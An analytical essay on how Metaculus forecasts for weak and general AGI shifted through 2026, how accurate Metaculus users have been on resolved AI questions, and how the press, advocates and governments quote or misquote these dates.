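The weak AGI date kept moving later, by nine months between November 2025 and July 2026, while the general AI date moved ten months earlier. The difference makes some sense if forecasters expected AI to speed up research. Faster research could bring forward the robot required for general AI, which was forecast to be more than seven years away, but it would do little for a weak AGI system that might already be possible and had yet to be tested.

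The smaller changes in the general AI date deserve less attention. The date moved six months later between March and June, then four months earlier by the end of July. Given the October 2025 curve, one new forecaster who put all their probability after the median would have moved the date three or four months later, so two such forecasters could have caused the whole spring delay.

### The size of the fall

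Between 26 July and 26 October 2026, the weak AGI date moved 355 days earlier and the general AI date about 23 months earlier. The weak AGI change is larger than it looks because the date had been moving later for so long. If the date had stayed two years away, the October median would have been November 2028, 14 months later than it actually was.

The probability of weak AGI also rose more than that of general AI. On the October curve, weak AGI has about a 61% chance of arriving by 23 August 2028, up from 50% in July. General AI has about a 58% chance of arriving by October 2032, also up from 50%. For comparison, the April 2022 fall added about 22 points to the chance of weak AGI arriving by the previous median date, and the fall around Gato added 14.

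No July quartiles are available for the general AI question, but its quartiles can be compared with those of October 2025. Over that year the lower quartile moved earlier by less than seven months, while the upper quartile moved earlier by almost nine years, from June 2045 to October 2036. Forecasters had mostly stopped expecting long delays, though the shorter scale may have exaggerated this change because it leaves less room for very late dates.

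### GPT-6 Astra and the claims that AGI had arrived

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, near the middle of the three months. Astra is a plausible cause of the fall on the weak AGI question. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a general-purpose model could explore an unfamiliar game and work out the rules. Many people regarded exploring Montezuma's Revenge as the last serious obstacle to meeting the question's criteria. A forecaster who had thought AI would need years to handle that game could reasonably have moved to an earlier date, even though nobody had published a qualifying run.

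Claims made around the launch could also have affected the weak AGI question, because a developer can settle it with a credible statement that its system meets the conditions. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim that year to have developed AGI. They were also right that OpenAI would not call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release. Eleven months later, OpenAI's president said that in his personal view AGI was here. His remark makes it easier to imagine a developer claiming that its system passes the question's four tests, though he did not address those tests.

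If many forecasters thought Astra itself might qualify, they would have put probability on early September 2026. The lower quartile in October was 23 September 2026, which fits this but isn't strong evidence. Metaculus probably records the curve in steps of almost eleven months, which are too wide to show a peak at Astra's release. Old forecasts also contribute some of the probability before that date.

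Astra is a weaker explanation for the change in the general AI date. It has no robot body, and its launch included no news about assembling a model car. Forecasters may have expected it to speed up robotics research, or they may have changed their dates without rereading the question's conditions, as some probably did in April 2022.

### The mathematics results

OpenAI's mathematics results came out in September and early October, and hardly anyone had expected them. One was a claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had not yet formally validated the solution. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median forecast for such a result was about 2054. He had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

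Neither Metaculus question requires original research, so neither depended on these results. But someone who had expected such results in the 2050s would have good reason to doubt their other dates too. They would probably move both AGI forecasts earlier, and might move the general one by more years because it was further away.

That is what happened to the two dates, but it doesn't show whether forecasters were responding to the mathematics or to Astra. A forecaster impressed by Astra could have done the same, and the two pieces of news came within a few weeks of each other. In September, Anthropic also published a graph of how much of its own research its models had automated, which could have had a similar effect.

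### New forecasters in autumn 2026

The number of newcomers is uncertain because Metaculus rounds its counts. The weak AGI question had about 1,800 forecasters in both July and October, so anywhere from 0 to 99 people could have joined in between.

Newcomers alone might have caused the fall, but this depends on the July curve, for which no quartiles survive. If that curve was as wide below its median as the August 2025 curve, forecasters in July gave weak AGI about a 31% chance of arriving by 3 September 2027. If nobody else updated, 99 newcomers would have needed to give it an average chance of 58% to bring the median to that date, and 50 newcomers would have needed 73%. Fewer than about 27 could not have done it even if they had all been certain that weak AGI would arrive by then. Existing forecasters could have had the same effect if 85 of them had returned and raised their average from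 31% to about 60%.

The comments suggest that interest did rise. The weak AGI question gained 25 comments in the three months to 20 June 2026 and 65 in the next four months, about twice as many per day. The general AI question gained only 20 between mid-March and late October, yet its date fell too. Comments are a poor guide to forecasts, since most users never write any, but if discussion surged on only one of the two questions, it can't fully explain why both dates fell.

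### What two readings leave open

Both dates moved earlier between the July and October readings, which show roughly how far they moved but not when. The change could have begun in August, before Astra, or come almost entirely in the days after 3 September. It could also have started only after the mathematics results in October. The dates may have been earlier in September than they were in October, then moved partway back.

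The chart on each question page could help explain the fall, but nobody seems to have published a dated description of it for these months. A sharp drop in the first week of September would suggest that forecasters were responding to Astra or the claims about it, while a steady decline from early August would suggest a broader cause. With either pattern, only Metaculus's own records could show whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones had joined.

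Individual forecasters also moved their dates earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates were slightly earlier than before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), and Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* document much larger revisions in November. The main cause of these was a report on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR released the report on 5 November, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so it can't have contributed to a fall that Metaculus already showed on 26 October. Some sceptics were unconvinced by the report because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Zvi, by contrast, complained that people should have made many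 of these revisions months earlier.

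## How Metaculus did on AI questions that have resolved

Metaculus users have done better than blind guessing on AI questions that have resolved, but most of those questions ran for months rather than years. On early yes-or-no questions, users expected somewhat more progress than occurred. More recently, AI has reached some milestones well before the dates users had forecast.

### The first study: 41 deadlines

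A volunteer researcher gathered data on all 259 AI questions then on Metaculus and posted an analysis on the EA Forum. For each question, the researcher used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through the question's life, when some people had forecast but the answer was rarely obvious yet. By that point, the median question in Metaculus's special section for AI had only 12 forecasts, compared with 39 for the other AI questions.

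Forty-one of the resolved yes-or-no questions asked whether some development would happen by a deadline. The forecasts were typically made 77 days ahead, and all were made less than a year ahead. Their probabilities implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been accurate and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been about 2.5%.

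But AI questions are not independent, since one chip shortage or new method can affect many of them at once, so the low number is less surprising than 2.5% suggests. The researcher repeated the calculation for a more sceptical user, using the lower-quartile forecast on each question. This gave an expected total of about 14 developments and a 25% chance of 11 or fewer. The researcher concluded that there was weak evidence of a bias towards expecting AI developments too soon.

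Some forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with AI's abilities. Scores on some tasks improved less than expected, apparently because nobody had tried to raise them. In another case, developers had met the technical conditions but had not submitted their work to a journal, which the question also required. A third forecast was wrong because cryptocurrency mining pushed up the price of graphics chips. Forecasts on the weak AGI question could fail for similar reasons.

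The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The community prediction scored 0.203, almost exactly the score expected if its probabilities were correct. Its overall level of confidence was therefore about right, even though it leaned towards Yes.

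That is a modest achievement. Giving each of the 41 developments a 30% chance, without reading the questions, would have scored 0.197. Any fixed probability from 19% to 34% would have scored better than the community, though choosing one in that range would have required guessing that most such questions resolve No.

The researcher also looked at 16 questions about quantities. Progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on the other eight, so the forecasts showed no bias. But only two of the 16 outcomes fell between the forecasts' quartiles, where about half should have fallen. Even allowing for the small sample, the forecasters were much too confident. The two outcomes that fell within the range were both for questions about the number of papers on a topic, which forecasters can estimate by extending a trend.

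### The "near chance" criticism

Critics called the site's performance on yes-or-no AI questions "near chance", based on a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied with an analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones that had resolved. Metaculus found that the 0.237 came from a small subset of the yes-or-no questions, and that the score for all 64 was 0.207. The Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records, did better, at 0.182.

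| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecast without any knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus calculated these scores differently from the volunteer. It averaged each score over the period from the first forecast to the question's close, so a forecast that stood for two months counted twice as much as one that stood for a month. That period includes the final weeks, when the answer may be nearly known, which should improve the scores. Metaculus's 0.207 is still slightly worse than the volunteer's 0.203, though the two sets of questions differ.

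In its defence, Metaculus pointed out that someone who enters random probabilities will average 0.33. It also argued that a score can be close to 0.25 because the questions are hard. If an event has a 40% chance, a forecaster who says exactly 40% can expect a score of 0.24. When Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming every community prediction in its sample was exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The data therefore don't rule out perfect calibration, where events given a 30% chance, for example, happen 30% of the time.

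This answers the claim that users did no better than a coin flip. However, forecasters can be well calibrated without knowing which developments are coming. The person who always says 30%, for example, was nearly well calibrated. Metaculus compared its users only with a constant 50% forecast and with random guesses. A harder test would have been to compare them with someone who knew only the usual share of Yes answers, and the community failed that test on the volunteer's 41 questions.

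For the numerical questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats a forecast of a date as a series of yes-or-no forecasts (will it happen by January, by February, by March?) and averages their Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, 44% better than a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the scale. Metaculus resampled the questions and put the probability of doing as badly as the even forecast below 0.1%, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

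But the even spread is easy to beat. On a question whose scale runs from 2021 to 2100, it gives a 50% chance to dates after 2060, and few people would put the chance that high for a programming contest. The score is also compatible with the volunteer's finding of overconfidence, because forecasters can put their curves in roughly the right place and still make them too narrow. In a reply to a reader, one of the Metaculus researchers confirmed that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical AI questions. If users are also overconfident on the AGI questions, their quartiles are too close together.

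Another reader asked for the data and the analysis, because Metaculus had an obvious interest in the outcome. The researcher pointed the reader to the site's data interface and offered to send the code. Metaculus cautioned that a good record on AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

### Why resolved date questions look early

Among questions that ask when something will happen, those that have resolved give a misleading picture. Suppose that users forecast 100 unrelated events at the start of 2020. They give each a 25% chance of happening by 2025, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and these probabilities are exactly right. Someone who checks only the resolved questions would then find the following:

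| Checked at the start of | Questions resolved | Event came before the median date | Event came after the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 2030 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2040 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Once all have resolved | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The forecasters made no mistake, but in 2025 the 25 resolved questions would suggest that they had badly underestimated the speed of events. All 25 events came before the lower quartile of the forecasts, because the events that would take longer had not happened yet and their questions were missing from the sample. On questions with scales that run to 2100 or 2200, this distortion can last for decades.

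The volunteer's data show the same pattern. Of 41 date questions about AI, seven had resolved, six of them before their median date and five of those before the lower quartile. To correct for the distortion, the volunteer counted the open questions too and checked how many of the 41 events should have happened by then:

| Forecast chance that the event would have happened by then | Questions | Events that had happened |
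|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

Even using the lowest probability in each of the last three rows, forecasters expected almost six of those 11 events to happen, and four had. By this count they were slightly too optimistic about progress, the opposite of what the seven resolved questions suggest. This evidence is weak because comments suggested that one of the open questions in the last row should already have resolved.

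Overdue questions of this kind can distort the record by themselves. The person who wrote many of them told the volunteer that up to 40 would be resolved within weeks, but 18 months later this had not happened. The scores also exclude annulled questions, one of which was about AI's ability to forecast.

### Olympiad medals

AI won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, earlier than Metaculus users expected. In December 2024, the median forecast for the question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) was 25 February 2026, with quartiles of 26 March 2025 and 4 October 2027.

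The question resolved to 3 February 2025, apparently the date of an OpenAI paper reporting that o3 had reached gold-medal level on the 2024 problems. That was more than a year before the December median but only seven weeks before the lower quartile, so users had given slightly less than a 25% chance to such an early result. Only 41 people had answered by November 2025, and this is one of the questions that resolved early, so it can't show that users generally forecast dates that are too late.

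The forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad are harder to judge. OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that its model had reached gold-medal level, and Google DeepMind had a gold-level result the same month. A few weeks earlier, traders on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had put the chance of a gold by the end of that year at 45%.

But neither of the two Metaculus questions on the subject asked about just any AI. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires a system that others can download and use. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* requires a language model that is open to the public, and neither company had released its winning model. The medians moved like this:

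| Date of copy | Open-source AI | Publicly available language model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | July 2026 | – |
| Probably winter or spring 2025 | 12 June 2026 | – |
| March 2025 | – | 21 November 2025 |
| Early July 2025 | 21 June 2026 | 10 January 2026 |
| August 2025 | 15 August 2026 | – |
| November 2025 | 28 August 2026 | 24 July 2026 |

Both dates moved later after the laboratories announced their results. The timing of the annual contest, held each July, may explain this surprising shift. If forecasters thought that a qualifying model had to compete in a new contest, the next chance after July 2025 was July 2026, and by November both medians were shortly after that. The forecasters may have been right to give more weight to the resolution conditions than to the announcements.

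On 27 November 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (Willison, 2025) described an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a gold-medal score on that year's problems. If Metaculus administrators accepted this result, the open-source milestone came nine months before the median but well within the quartiles. To accept it, they would have had to allow a test on problems that were already public. A reader of *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had warned that models might have seen such problems in training. No record of a ruling seems to be available.

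### Benchmark scores and claims of AGI

The best-known misses on AI benchmark scores come from another forecasting site, Hypermind, so they aren't part of Metaculus's record. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best model of June 2022 to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of competition problems, but Minerva solved about half. They also expected a best score of about 57% on MMLU, where Chinchilla reached about 68%. These results suggest that careful forecasters could badly underestimate a single year of progress.

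Metaculus users also forecast the best score that AI will reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test with coloured-grid puzzles. In late October 2026, the median forecast was 96.5%, with quartiles of 94.4% and 98.3%. With about two months left, users were mostly reporting how well models already scored. A forecast from January would test their foresight much better, but none seems to survive.

The questions on whether laboratories would claim to have built AGI, such as the one about OpenAI and GPT-5, have resolved in the forecasters' favour, but they are easy. A user who gives 1% to something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.0001. If Metaculus added 36 such questions to the 64 in its analysis, the community's score would fall from 0.207 to about 0.13, although nobody would have become better at forecasting AI. Whether a company claims to have built AGI also depends on its lawyers and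 investors as well as on the technology.

### AI forecasters against human forecasters

In April 2021 a Metaculus user asked when an AI would become better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. The median forecast for the question, *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021), was 2031 in March 2025, with quartiles of 2026 and 2043. In October 2025 the median was January 2031, and the quartiles were 23 August 2026 and August 2040.

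On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In the previous Cup, humans came first and second and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

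The win did not resolve the 2021 question, because Metaculus had already annulled it. A copy of Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* from 6 June 2026 shows the annulment and a last median of August 2032. The question's resolution criteria and the reason for the annulment do not seem to be available, so it is unclear whether a Cup win would have counted. Since October, the median had moved back by about a year and a half, to a later date, while AI forecasters were improving quickly. Only four people had joined in that time, so many of the forecasts may have been old.

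By itself, an AI winning one Cup would be weak evidence that AI forecasts better than humans. Most entrants are amateurs, and some answer only a few questions. Entrants also earn points by forecasting early, answering many questions and updating often, which is much less work for a program than for a person. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, likens Cup placings to exhibition results.

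Metaculus runs a stricter test, in which AI forecasters (bots) compete against Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their forecasting record and pays. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus put 297 questions to 173 bots and gave 99 of those questions to ten Pros, whose forecasts the bots could not see. It then compared the Pros' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

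The bots scored −1.25 against the Pros, where 0 means equal accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros' slight lead could therefore be due to chance. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot.

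In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench is the institute's continually updated set of forecasting questions. In June, ten Metaculus users had given a median of February 2028 for language models beating superforecasters on it. Parity falls short of beating them, but it suggests that the users' date was too late.

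Metaculus (2024) also asked when an AI would be among the site's best forecasters. In July 2025, the 17 people who had answered gave a median of 11 February 2028 and a lower quartile of 27 August 2026. If a Cup win is enough to count, this happened nine days after the lower quartile, which was earlier than most of them expected but not very surprising.

Metaculus staff were slightly too optimistic over a much shorter period. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models could overtake the community prediction by April and the Pros by mid-2027. A later synthesis, *AI forecasting in 2026*, still describes bots as approaching the community's accuracy. In July, Metaculus users gave a 98% chance that an AI would beat a team of Pros in some tournament before 2030 (*Will any AI system beat a team of human pros*). One win is enough for that question to resolve Yes, so even an AI no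 better than the Pros would probably succeed after enough tournaments.

### How other forecasters did

Forecasters outside Metaculus did fairly well on benchmarks over a single year. In early 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
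| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of these people worked in AI or had studied it, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even this group underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. They also overestimated public concern about technology and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high", which OpenAI did.

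People who expected AGI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the tests capture most of what matters and the other thinks they capture little. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right.

Forecasts made later in 2025 look worse. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had most underestimated the progress that followed, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less. For example, most forecasters on a panel he had joined expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so that April. Metaculus users did not answer the same questions, so these results don't show whether they would have done better.

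A November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for such misses. The first is that AI abilities tend to advance together, so a long list of underestimates may amount to a single mistake, and even good forecasters make some mistakes. The second is that superforecasters' usual method works badly for AI. They start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which causes errors if AI progress is unusually fast and steady. If the method is at fault, forecasters will keep predicting AGI dates that are too late, whereas a single mistake may not recur.

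### From months to years

The evidence of skill on Metaculus comes mostly from short forecasts. In late October 2026, the median forecast for general AI was four years away, about 19 times as long as the typical 77 days in the volunteer's study. Even the best forecasters are less accurate about more distant events. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, but even 300 days is much shorter than four years.

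A forecasting error that hardly matters over months can also grow large over years. Suppose a forecaster expects an AI ability to double every six months, but it doubles every four. After three months her estimate is only 16% too low, and she may score well. After four years the ability has improved 4,096-fold, rather than the 256-fold she expected. If AGI needed roughly a 1,000-fold improvement, it would arrive after three years and four months, rather than the five years she expected.

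The AGI questions also require several conditions to be met at once. If each of the four conditions for general AI had an 80% chance of being within reach by the end of 2030, the chance of all four would be 41% if they were independent, and 80% if they all depended on the same advances. Forecasters could therefore be right about each condition and still be wrong about the combination by a factor of two. Somebody must also run the tests, and the judges must accept the result, which lowers both chances further.

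People who have learned from short questions to read resolution criteria closely, and to allow for the possibility that nobody tries to meet them, will avoid some mistakes on the AGI questions too. But the community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, not to skilled forecasters, so these people may have little influence on it.

The weak AGI question is a small test of forecasts over longer periods. Its median dates from spring and summer 2023 and from the end of December 2024 had all passed by 26 October 2026, and the question was still open. Unless the judges eventually accept a model from before those dates, forecasters expected a qualifying system too soon, although they underestimated AI on many benchmarks during the same years.

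The dates that have already passed amount to little more than one test, because they are all too early for the same reason, which is that the announcement hasn't come. That test is also weak evidence, since an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. The dates that forecasters gave in August 2020 and October 2021 are still years away.

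## How the dates are quoted in the press, policy and advocacy

Most people who know the Metaculus dates for AGI have probably read them in an article rather than on Metaculus. Careers advisers, journalists, investors and writers of introductory websites quote them, while governments and parliaments seem to do so very rarely. Writers who quote a forecast usually give the year, but often leave out which question it answers, when it was current and how uncertain the forecasters were.

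### Careers advice, explainers, news and investment

80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing a career, is among the more careful users of the forecasts. It treats Metaculus forecasters as one of five groups whose views bear on whether AGI could arrive before 2030. In February 2026 it quoted a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. These figures came from the general AI question, whose median was April 2033 in a copy that Longterm Wiki fetched that month. The charity added that both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier, criticised the question's definition of AGI, and warned that the forecasters seem to be "unusually into AI".

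It concludes only that expert opinion can neither rule AGI in nor rule it out in the near future. But it also argues that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, just as a passenger should take it seriously if 30% of experts say the plane will explode. This kind of argument needs a substantial chance of early AGI, but not one as high as 50%, so the date by which a forecast gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving is more relevant to it than the median.

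Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, wanted to show that public debate had not caught up with how soon many forecasters expect powerful AI. In *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, a World Economic Forum reprint of his article, Roser (2023) gives a Metaculus median of 2040 as of November 2022. He doesn't name the question, but it is probably the one on general AI, since he counts 315 forecasters and that question had 314 in October. Although the headline refers to experts, he states that these forecasters "are not experts in AI".

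The Decoder reported in a 2023 headline that Metaculus "predicts human-like AI by 2026", which was the median date for the weak AGI question. The article's text separates the two questions and lists several conditions of each, which is more than most articles do, although it describes the model Ferrari only as "a car". Someone who remembers only the headline would now count it as a failed prediction, although the forecasters had given only even odds of weak AGI by that date.

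ARK Invest manages funds that invest in technology companies, so a chart of a shrinking wait for AGI supports its case to investors. Its *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) shows the wait falling to eight years by 3 January 2024, then continuing along two lines, one for a "well-tuned" forecast and the other for what happens "if forecast error continues". The second line assumes that forecasters will keep being surprised in the same direction, much like the extrapolation that put AGI at Halloween 2023. That pattern did not continue, and in November 2025, almost two years after ARK's reading, the wait was still 7.7 years.

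According to the small print, ARK derived some of its estimates for general AI from forecasts on a "weaker benchmark", presumably the weak AGI question. This may explain the chart's puzzling first value of 80 years, but ARK doesn't describe the calculation.

### Governments and parliaments

The clearest official citation is in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a paper by the UK Government Office for Science. It reports that surveys put a 50% chance of human-level AI somewhere between 2040 and 2068. It adds, without giving a date, that some "prediction platforms expect AGI much sooner". The note to that sentence cites only the weak AGI question, accessed in October 2023.

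The mix-up did little harm, because the sentence would also have been true of the general AI question, whose median was in the early 2030s. But an official who followed the reference would have found a date several years earlier, for a system that had to meet a much lower standard.

The same paper calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress and can draw on too narrow a pool of expertise. It also questions whether focusing on AGI is productive, because a model could be dangerous without matching people at everything. The office therefore wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. Officials who take this view have little use for a median date, which may be one reason so few policy documents quote one.

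Other policy papers argue from different evidence. The timeline passage in the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, also from 2023, relies on surveys of researchers and trends in computing. The Millennium Project (2025), a research group that studies the future, presented the views of a panel on AGI to inform the UN General Assembly. The panel thought AGI might well arrive within five years, and pointed to scaling laws (the observed relation between a model's size and its performance) and record investment. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) cites "empirical trends and expert judgement".

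Politicians also give dates without a source. On 3 February 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Ranger told the House of Lords that "most experts predict" AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Those dates were 7 to 12 years later than the Metaculus median for general AI. He did not name the experts or define AGI, so nobody can check the claim. He may have had a survey of researchers in mind, because a large one from 2023 gave 2047.

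### From "50 years away" to "2070"

In its February 2026 text, 80,000 Hours wrote that the general AI median had been "50 years away as recently as 2020". TechBullion (2026), a business and technology site, almost certainly drew on that passage, because its article has the same two probabilities, the same "nearly 2,000" contributors and the same phrase about 2020. The claim then changed within the article:

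| Place | Starting point | End point | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 50 years away in 2020 | 2033 | Metaculus forecasters |
| TechBullion, main text | 2070 | 2033 | Metaculus contributors |
| TechBullion, opening | 2060 to 2070 | 2033 | The median expert |
| TechBullion, closing | 2060 | 2033 | "The expert community" |

Adding 50 years to 2020 gives 2070, which makes a round number look like a recorded date. The median was probably in the 2040s or early 2050s for most of late 2020, so the fall to 2033 was at most about 20 years, not the 37 that a starting date of 2070 implies.

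TechBullion kept the 25% date but left out the four conditions and the warning about who the forecasters are. It also told readers that the fall in forecast dates was "accelerating", and left out its source's report that they had moved later over the most recent twelve months.

People were still quoting the February figures in June 2026. The median they quoted was about right by luck, because the forecast had moved to an earlier date in March and returned to early 2033 by June. Anyone who repeated that median in late October would have given a date more than two years later than the forecast at the time.

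### Mistakes that recur

The most misleading mistake is to mix up the two questions. A Longterm Wiki table gives a single "Metaculus median" for each year, which appears to fall by about three years, from 2030 in the 2025 entry to November 2027 in the 2026 entry. The first date fits the general AI question in early 2025, and the second fits the weak AGI question in November 2025. Both medians moved later during 2025, but combining them makes the forecast appear to have moved earlier. The same column has an entry for 2018, two years before either question opened.

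Even writers who choose the right question often omit its conditions. FutureSearch charts Metaculus forecasts beside those of individual researchers, using a single definition: AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasts. It certainly is for Metaculus's general AI question, which also has a robot condition.

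80,000 Hours compares Metaculus users with superforecasters who in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, and mistakenly describes the two groups as using the same definition. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' question had only some of the conditions of Metaculus's general AI question. The superforecasters gave a later date for an easier target, so they disagreed with Metaculus users more than the comparison suggests.

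When space is short, writers drop the quartiles first, though some keep one. The February figures from 80,000 Hours include the 25% date but not the 75% date, which was June 2045 in the previous October's version. Readers therefore learn how early AGI might arrive but not how late. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a post about surveys of researchers, recommends giving a range rather than a median year, and its example runs from 2048 to 2103. This advice also suits Metaculus forecasts, provided the writer explains that half of the probability lies outside the range between the quartiles.

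AISafety.info's introductory article *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* (2025) lists Metaculus among its sources. A reader objected to describing the site's forecasters as experts, since Metaculus "accepts predictions from just anybody". The authors agreed and offered a footnote, but defended including Metaculus because its record compares well with that of many AI experts and superforecasters. The reader replied that a footnote was not enough when the main text used Metaculus to support a claim about what experts think.

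A good record is a reason to quote Metaculus, but it doesn't make its users experts on AI, and calling them experts hides a disagreement between the two groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. That same month, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2033. Different definitions account for some of the gap, since the institute asked about AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

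The same reader added that Metaculus is "not even a prediction market". The piece had not called it one, but Longterm Wiki does, and TechBullion moves from Metaculus to the markets Kalshi and Polymarket by saying that "prediction markets tell a similar story". The 40% it cites from Kalshi is the chance that OpenAI in particular achieves AGI by 2030. Readers who take Metaculus for a market will wrongly assume that its forecasters lose money when their predictions are wrong.

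Old forecasts are hard to spot when they are given a new date. *AGI Timelines* (2026), a newsletter, put the general AI median at 2031 in February 2026, with a lower quartile of 2027, and weak AGI at about 2027. Copies of the Metaculus pages from that month show April 2033 for general AI and February 2028 for weak AGI. All three of the newsletter's figures would fit late 2024, so they probably came from an old source. The newsletter said the general AI median had moved from 2032 or 2033 to 2031 in response to that month's new models, but since November it had moved earlier by only four months.

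A writer can also date a forecast correctly but leave it in place too long. A May 2026 copy of *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* still gave the weak AGI median as 2027, "as of July 2025", though the median had since moved to 2028. The 80,000 Hours article mixes forecasts from different dates. The forecast in its text is from February 2026, and those in its summary table are from January 2025. Its chart caption describes a fall "from 50 years to five years", which must date from about the same winter as the table.

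That caption combines the highest early figure for general AI with the lowest reading before autumn 2026. It also counts the wait instead of the date, so about five of the 45 years are just time passing. Almost any trend is available to a writer who can choose where to start. Measured to the October 2026 median of 8 November 2030, the general AI date has moved as follows:

| Starting point | Median then | Change by October 2026 |
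|---|---|---|
| "50 years away" in 2020 | about 2070 | about 40 years earlier |
| Start of April 2022 | mid-2057 | about 27 years earlier |
| July 2022 | 28 June 2036 | over 5 years earlier |
| Spring or summer 2023 | October 2031 | about 1 year earlier |
| Early 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 7 months later |
| November 2025 | August 2033 | almost 3 years earlier |

The shift in the weak AGI forecast also depends on which part of 2020 it is measured from. The forecast date has moved about 22 years earlier since the first weeks of 2020, but only four or five years earlier since that August.

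### Whether to quote them at all

Despite all this, the Metaculus dates have advantages that few other AGI forecasts share. The definition is public and each reading is from a particular day, so anyone can compare a quotation with an archived copy, which is how the mistakes above came to light. Lord Ranger's dates could be just as wrong, and nobody could show it. Surveys of researchers appear every year or so at best, whereas Metaculus shows its users' current views, including when they become less optimistic.

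Metaculus will also eventually resolve the questions, so people who disagree can use them to settle bets, even if they can't agree on what superintelligence means. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* offered a bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, on whether Metaculus's question about superintelligent AI would resolve by the end of 2028.

The main objection is that a precise date for the wrong event may be worse than no date, for example if someone uses the general AI forecast to plan for the loss of office jobs. Few readers will look up the definition on the Metaculus page, so careful wording there does not help them much.

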